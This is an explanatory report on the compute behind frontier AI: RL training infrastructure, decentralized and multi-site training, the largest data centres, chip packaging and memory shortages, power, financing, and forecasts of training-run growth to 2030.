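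Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous methods. In the older one, the generators write a large batch and the trainers use it to adjust the model several times. In the other, PipelineRL, the generators write continuously. When new parameters arrive, the generators switch to them in the middle of an attempt, although their stored results still come from the old version. The trainers pause only if they get too far ahead of the generators, and a limit of eight steps worked best. Both methods had similar ceilings, but PipelineRL approached its ceiling with less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

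The best split of chips between generating text and training on it depends on the task. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, but generators spend much of their time waiting for memory, so they can need as many chips as trainers do. *LlamaRL* used half its chips for generation in the fastest run with its largest model. The generators' share can be higher if the developer discards many attempts. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, it discarded groups of attempts that all got the same score, and its generators used four times as much compute as its trainers.

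### More memory, storage and ordinary processors

For generating text, a chip's memory often matters more than its calculation speed. An NVIDIA GB200 system with 72 chips has about 13 terabytes of memory, compared with 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. Each context of a million tokens takes another 28 gigabytes, so the GB200 system's remaining memory can hold about 400 such contexts.

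Contexts of that length are becoming common. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes a model from October 2026 that accepts a million tokens and has only 42 billion active parameters. If a data centre serves more long sessions than its chips can hold, it has to either move some of the stored results to cheaper memory or solid-state drives while the agents wait for their tools, or recalculate them when the agents resume.

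Fast storage also saves chip time when a job starts. *Meta slashes AI loading times from hours to minutes after rebuilding storage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Meta cut loading times from hours to minutes by rebuilding its storage with more solid-state drives. The drives are expensive, but they cost less than leaving AI chips idle.

Agents also need ordinary processors for their tools and sandboxes, and Omdia forecasts that they will need about one for each AI chip. An H100 server typically has one for every four AI chips, and NVIDIA's standard GB200 system has one for every two. Slides from the Hot Chips conference (2025) show that Meta's version of the GB200 system, Catalina, already has one for each AI chip.

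Catalina only weakly supports Omdia's forecast, because Meta wanted the extra processors at least partly for networking. The design gives each AI chip 800 gigabits a second of connections to the rest of the cluster. Operators could also manage with fewer processors by pausing sandboxes while the model is thinking. Moonshot does this for up to 98% of a sandbox's life, and at that rate one processor core could in principle serve 50 sandboxes. The ratio developers need will depend on how much work their agents' tools do. Searching a file takes very little processing, while compiling a large program and running its tests can keep many cores busy for minutes.

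### Training across several sites

Spreading training over several data centres makes it easier to find enough electricity, and RL suits this better than pretraining. When Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL, each step used 768 attempts of up to about 14,000 tokens. Sending those tokens and their probabilities to the trainers takes less than 0.1 gigabytes, and sending the new parameters back to the generators takes about 16 gigabytes. The generators can keep writing with the old parameters until the new ones arrive. In pretraining, by contrast, the sites would have to exchange about 16 gigabytes of corrections at every step, and none of them could start the next step until the exchange was complete.

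Pretraining across distant sites is still possible with a good enough network. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* worked through a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as large as Grok 4's, to test the network rather than to plan a real model. The run would use 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power in total. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens, several times the estimated stock of good text.

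A run of 100 days would need 1.8 million adjustments, one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange between sites to add no more than 5% to that interval, or about a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the corrections come to about 1.15 million gigabits, which a connection of 6 million gigabits a second can send in 0.19 seconds. The whole exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds.

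Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Companies have already split training between buildings on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

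Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure, and getting permits for fibre across several states takes work. A single campus can also run future training methods that need more communication than today's.

### Training over the internet

Smaller companies and volunteers without a private network can pool their chips over the internet, but ordinary connections are far too slow for standard pretraining. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging corrections for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days per step. The whole run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025).

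Several methods reduce the traffic. In one, DiLoCo, each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps before they combine results, which cuts communication 500-fold with little loss of performance. Participants can also send corrections as 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, participants trained separately for 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

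But the participants' models diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient as the number of participants grows. Going from one participant to eight was like losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extended that trend to 10,000 participants and estimated that a run would need about six times as much compute as in a single data centre.

RL avoids much of this problem because participants can write attempts without exchanging corrections. More than 800 machines or groups of machines across the internet wrote attempts used to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. But Prime Intellect, which specialises in this approach, trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

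Epoch AI concluded that pretraining a frontier-sized model over the internet is probably feasible, and that the harder part is assembling enough chips. The largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

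According to the study, this growth is unlikely to last long enough to close the gap this decade. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, several times Grok 4's total, but nobody has raised close to that much for training AI this way. The gap matters to governments because many proposals for regulating AI rely on monitoring large data centres, and a model trained on thousands of scattered machines would be much harder to detect.

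## How far can the build-out go, and what could slow it?

Developers prefer to train on a single campus, so the size of the largest campus is a rough guide to how large a training run can be. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing capacity of any known site, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. In mid-2024, the largest sites had about 100,000.

### How large the biggest sites are

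The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That estimate rests on only ten data points. When Epoch AI varied the data within its likely errors, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

Power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Colossus 2's computing hardware can draw about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, slightly ahead at 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 on average. New Carlisle's chips are less efficient, so it has considerably less computing capacity than Colossus 2. These are the sites with the most planned power:

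| Site | Companies using it | Planned power (megawatts) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,531 | 2027 |

The figures exclude cooling, which typically adds 20–40%, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

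Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should then reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. That is below the roughly 5 million that the trend implies for that date, though Epoch AI calls it a return to the trend. The capacity of the largest site would grow only about 2.2-fold a year from today's record to Hyperion.

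China is far behind on this measure. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Three possible growth rates

Training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year, while the capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold. Part of the difference comes from longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If run length had stayed constant, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4), close to the rate for the largest site. The leading developers have also been getting a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share stops rising, growth in their compute should slow towards that of new chip capacity, about 2.5-fold a year.

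| Growth per year | What it assumes | Growth over three years | Grok 4's compute grows 400-fold by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Past trend continues | 125× | Spring 2029 |
| 3.3× | Runs stop getting longer | 36× | Mid-2030 |
| 2.5× | Developers' share of chips also stops rising | 16× | Early 2032 |

The last column starts from Grok 4, the largest known training run, in July 2025. A 400-fold increase would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI forecast in 2024 for the end of the decade.

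The table assumes that the largest run keeps using the same share of a developer's chips, at the same utilisation and with the same number format. It also leaves out better methods, which would multiply effective compute by another 27 over three years in every row if efficiency improved threefold a year. The growth figure of 2.5 applies to the chips sold each quarter. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, and its growth would slow only gradually to the same rate.

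The assumption about a developer's own chips is the easiest to break. Final training runs used around 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Raising that share to 25% would allow a full year of growth at the old rate without any new chips. Developers can also link several sites for a single run.

Developers can probably keep increasing their share of the world's chips for only a few more years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their share would stop growing sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI expanded their compute as quickly.

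### How long can a training run last?

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of T years that ends on that date achieves an effective compute proportional to

T × g^(−T)

which is highest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

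The result depends heavily on how fast software improves. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the same formula gives a limit of only 4.6 months. The trend in run length implies that frontier runs already take about seven months, so they may have passed that limit. But developers can add new chips and adopt some improvements during a run, which makes a long run less wasteful than the formula implies.

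Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, a developer would have to use more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same pace.

### Memory, packaging and advanced chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which places processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but getting more packaging and memory required new production lines.

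Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity quickly, but it reportedly plans slower growth in the coming years. The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, and those for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The 2027 figure is a market rumour reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

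| Year | Packaging capacity (wafers a month) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9× |
| 2026 | 130,000 | about 1.9× |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | about 1.5× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | about 1.3× |

New computing capacity has recently grown 2.5-fold a year while packaging grew about 1.9-fold, so each packaged wafer provided about 1.3 times as much computing as a year earlier. If that gain per wafer continued, the planned packaging would support growth of about 2-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028, below the lowest rate in the projection. This is a rough calculation, and TSMC could expand faster than planned. Chip designers are also turning to other companies, including Intel, for packaging.

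Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Newer chips also need more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Agents with long contexts add to the demand.

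Advanced processors may run short next, because NVIDIA's new Rubin chips use a more advanced manufacturing process than the previous generation. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that by September 2026 TSMC was short of capacity for its two most advanced processes as well as packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told reporters in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

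So far these shortages have limited growth without stopping it. There are some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter (Epoch AI) and more than the total capacity of Colossus 2.

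### Building the sites

A large site takes about 2.1 years to go from breaking ground to one gigawatt of power. Epoch AI works this out from satellite images, permits and company statements, so the dates are approximate.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that construction times will hold back investment as projects grow. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a smaller one, see whether the resulting models make money, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

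| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | An upgraded chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

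By this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Current trends would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

Events since then have gone against the forecast. The essay reported that Meta's Hyperion would be finished in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it in 2028. The essay also put the growth of OpenAI's compute at about 2.2-fold a year by cost, but OpenAI has committed to roughly tripling its spending on compute in 2026. Companies can evidently shorten construction when enough money is at stake. Chip factories are much harder to speed up, because TSMC's suppliers need at least seven to nine months just to deliver packaging equipment.

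### Electricity and local opposition

In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on training. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, but delivering several gigawatts to one place within two years is difficult. Few existing power plants are that large, and most have already sold their output under long-term contracts.

Developers are increasingly building their own power supply. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest proposals are for AI campuses of several gigawatts that would run their own power systems off the grid. Many of these may never be finished. Chips cost much more than the electricity supply, so a company can afford expensive power if it gets the chips working sooner. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue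 through 2030* puts the cost of power infrastructure in 2030 at about 40% of the cost of the chips it serves.

Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

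These votes probably won't affect the largest sites due by early 2028, most of which are already under construction. They matter more for the next generation of sites, which developers have to choose soon. A company can move to a town that wants the tax revenue, but every refusal leaves fewer places with enough land and power. Off-grid power may ease worries about electricity bills, though it could make air pollution worse if it comes from burning gas.

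### Can companies pay for it?

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown 23%. Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year (The Next Web, 2026).

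The companies remain profitable and can raise money from investors. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon has sold bonds (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*).

AI developers with much shorter records have also been able to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced the expansion when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $35 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected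 debt.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information, however, calls capital the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. The executives on its panel came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and don't have Alphabet's profits. Both views may be right about different companies. The Anthropic example also relies on guarantees from suppliers that profit from the expansion, and if demand fell, those suppliers would lose money at the same time as their customers.

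Most of this debt depends on AI revenue continuing to rise, and so far it has. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026.

### Is a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 still possible?

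Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It assumed that training compute would keep growing about fourfold a year, and Grok 4 matched that trend almost exactly in July 2025. To reach the forecast size by the end of 2030, the largest run has to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4, slower than the past trend. But if no developer has exceeded Grok 4's training compute by the end of 2026, the required growth over the remaining four years rises to about 4.5-fold a year.

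The forecast also estimated how much power such a run would need. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

An estimate based on current plans gives a similar figure. Finishing the run in 8.6 months at 40% utilisation would take about 22 million H100-equivalents using 16-bit numbers, or 11 million using 8-bit numbers. That is three to six times Hyperion's planned capacity, and would require 5 to 10 gigawatts at Hyperion's ratio of power to computing.

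Companies had bought only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total only doubled each year, the forecast training run would need less than a tenth of the world's AI chips by the end of 2029. The run therefore still looks technically feasible, though it would probably use several linked sites. The forecast was less accurate about what would hold developers back, because shortages of packaging and memory, which limit chip production, have done so before power did.

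It is less clear whether any developer will want such a run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 1/2,000 of that compute, and a pretraining run of this size would need several times as much good text as is estimated to exist.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which can't keep rising for long. It estimates that the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which would be unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

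Financial analysts also expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027, then $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. With spending flat, new capacity would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. But analysts raised their 2026 forecast from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July 2026, so their figures for 2029 are weak evidence of a plateau.

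One reader of the essay expected growth of nearly 1.6-fold a year even after the slowdown, because factories would keep expanding and NVIDIA's profit margins would shrink. The author replied that eliminating those margins would cut costs only once, by at most 60%, and so shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on AI progress would not become obvious until 2031 or 2032, because developers would still be learning to use the chips they had.

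The slowdown is hard to avoid without very large revenues. Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's chips, total AI investment would have to more than double each year for their compute to grow fourfold annually. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to pass $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. AI revenue has grown quickly since the essay appeared in 2025, so the slowdown may come later than 2028, but revenue is still far from that scale.

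### Deliberate delay

Developers can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks.

The effect on the field as a whole is much smaller. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its announcement does not bind competitors. A pause shared by all the leading developers could have a larger effect, but data centres already under construction would still add chips during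 the pause.
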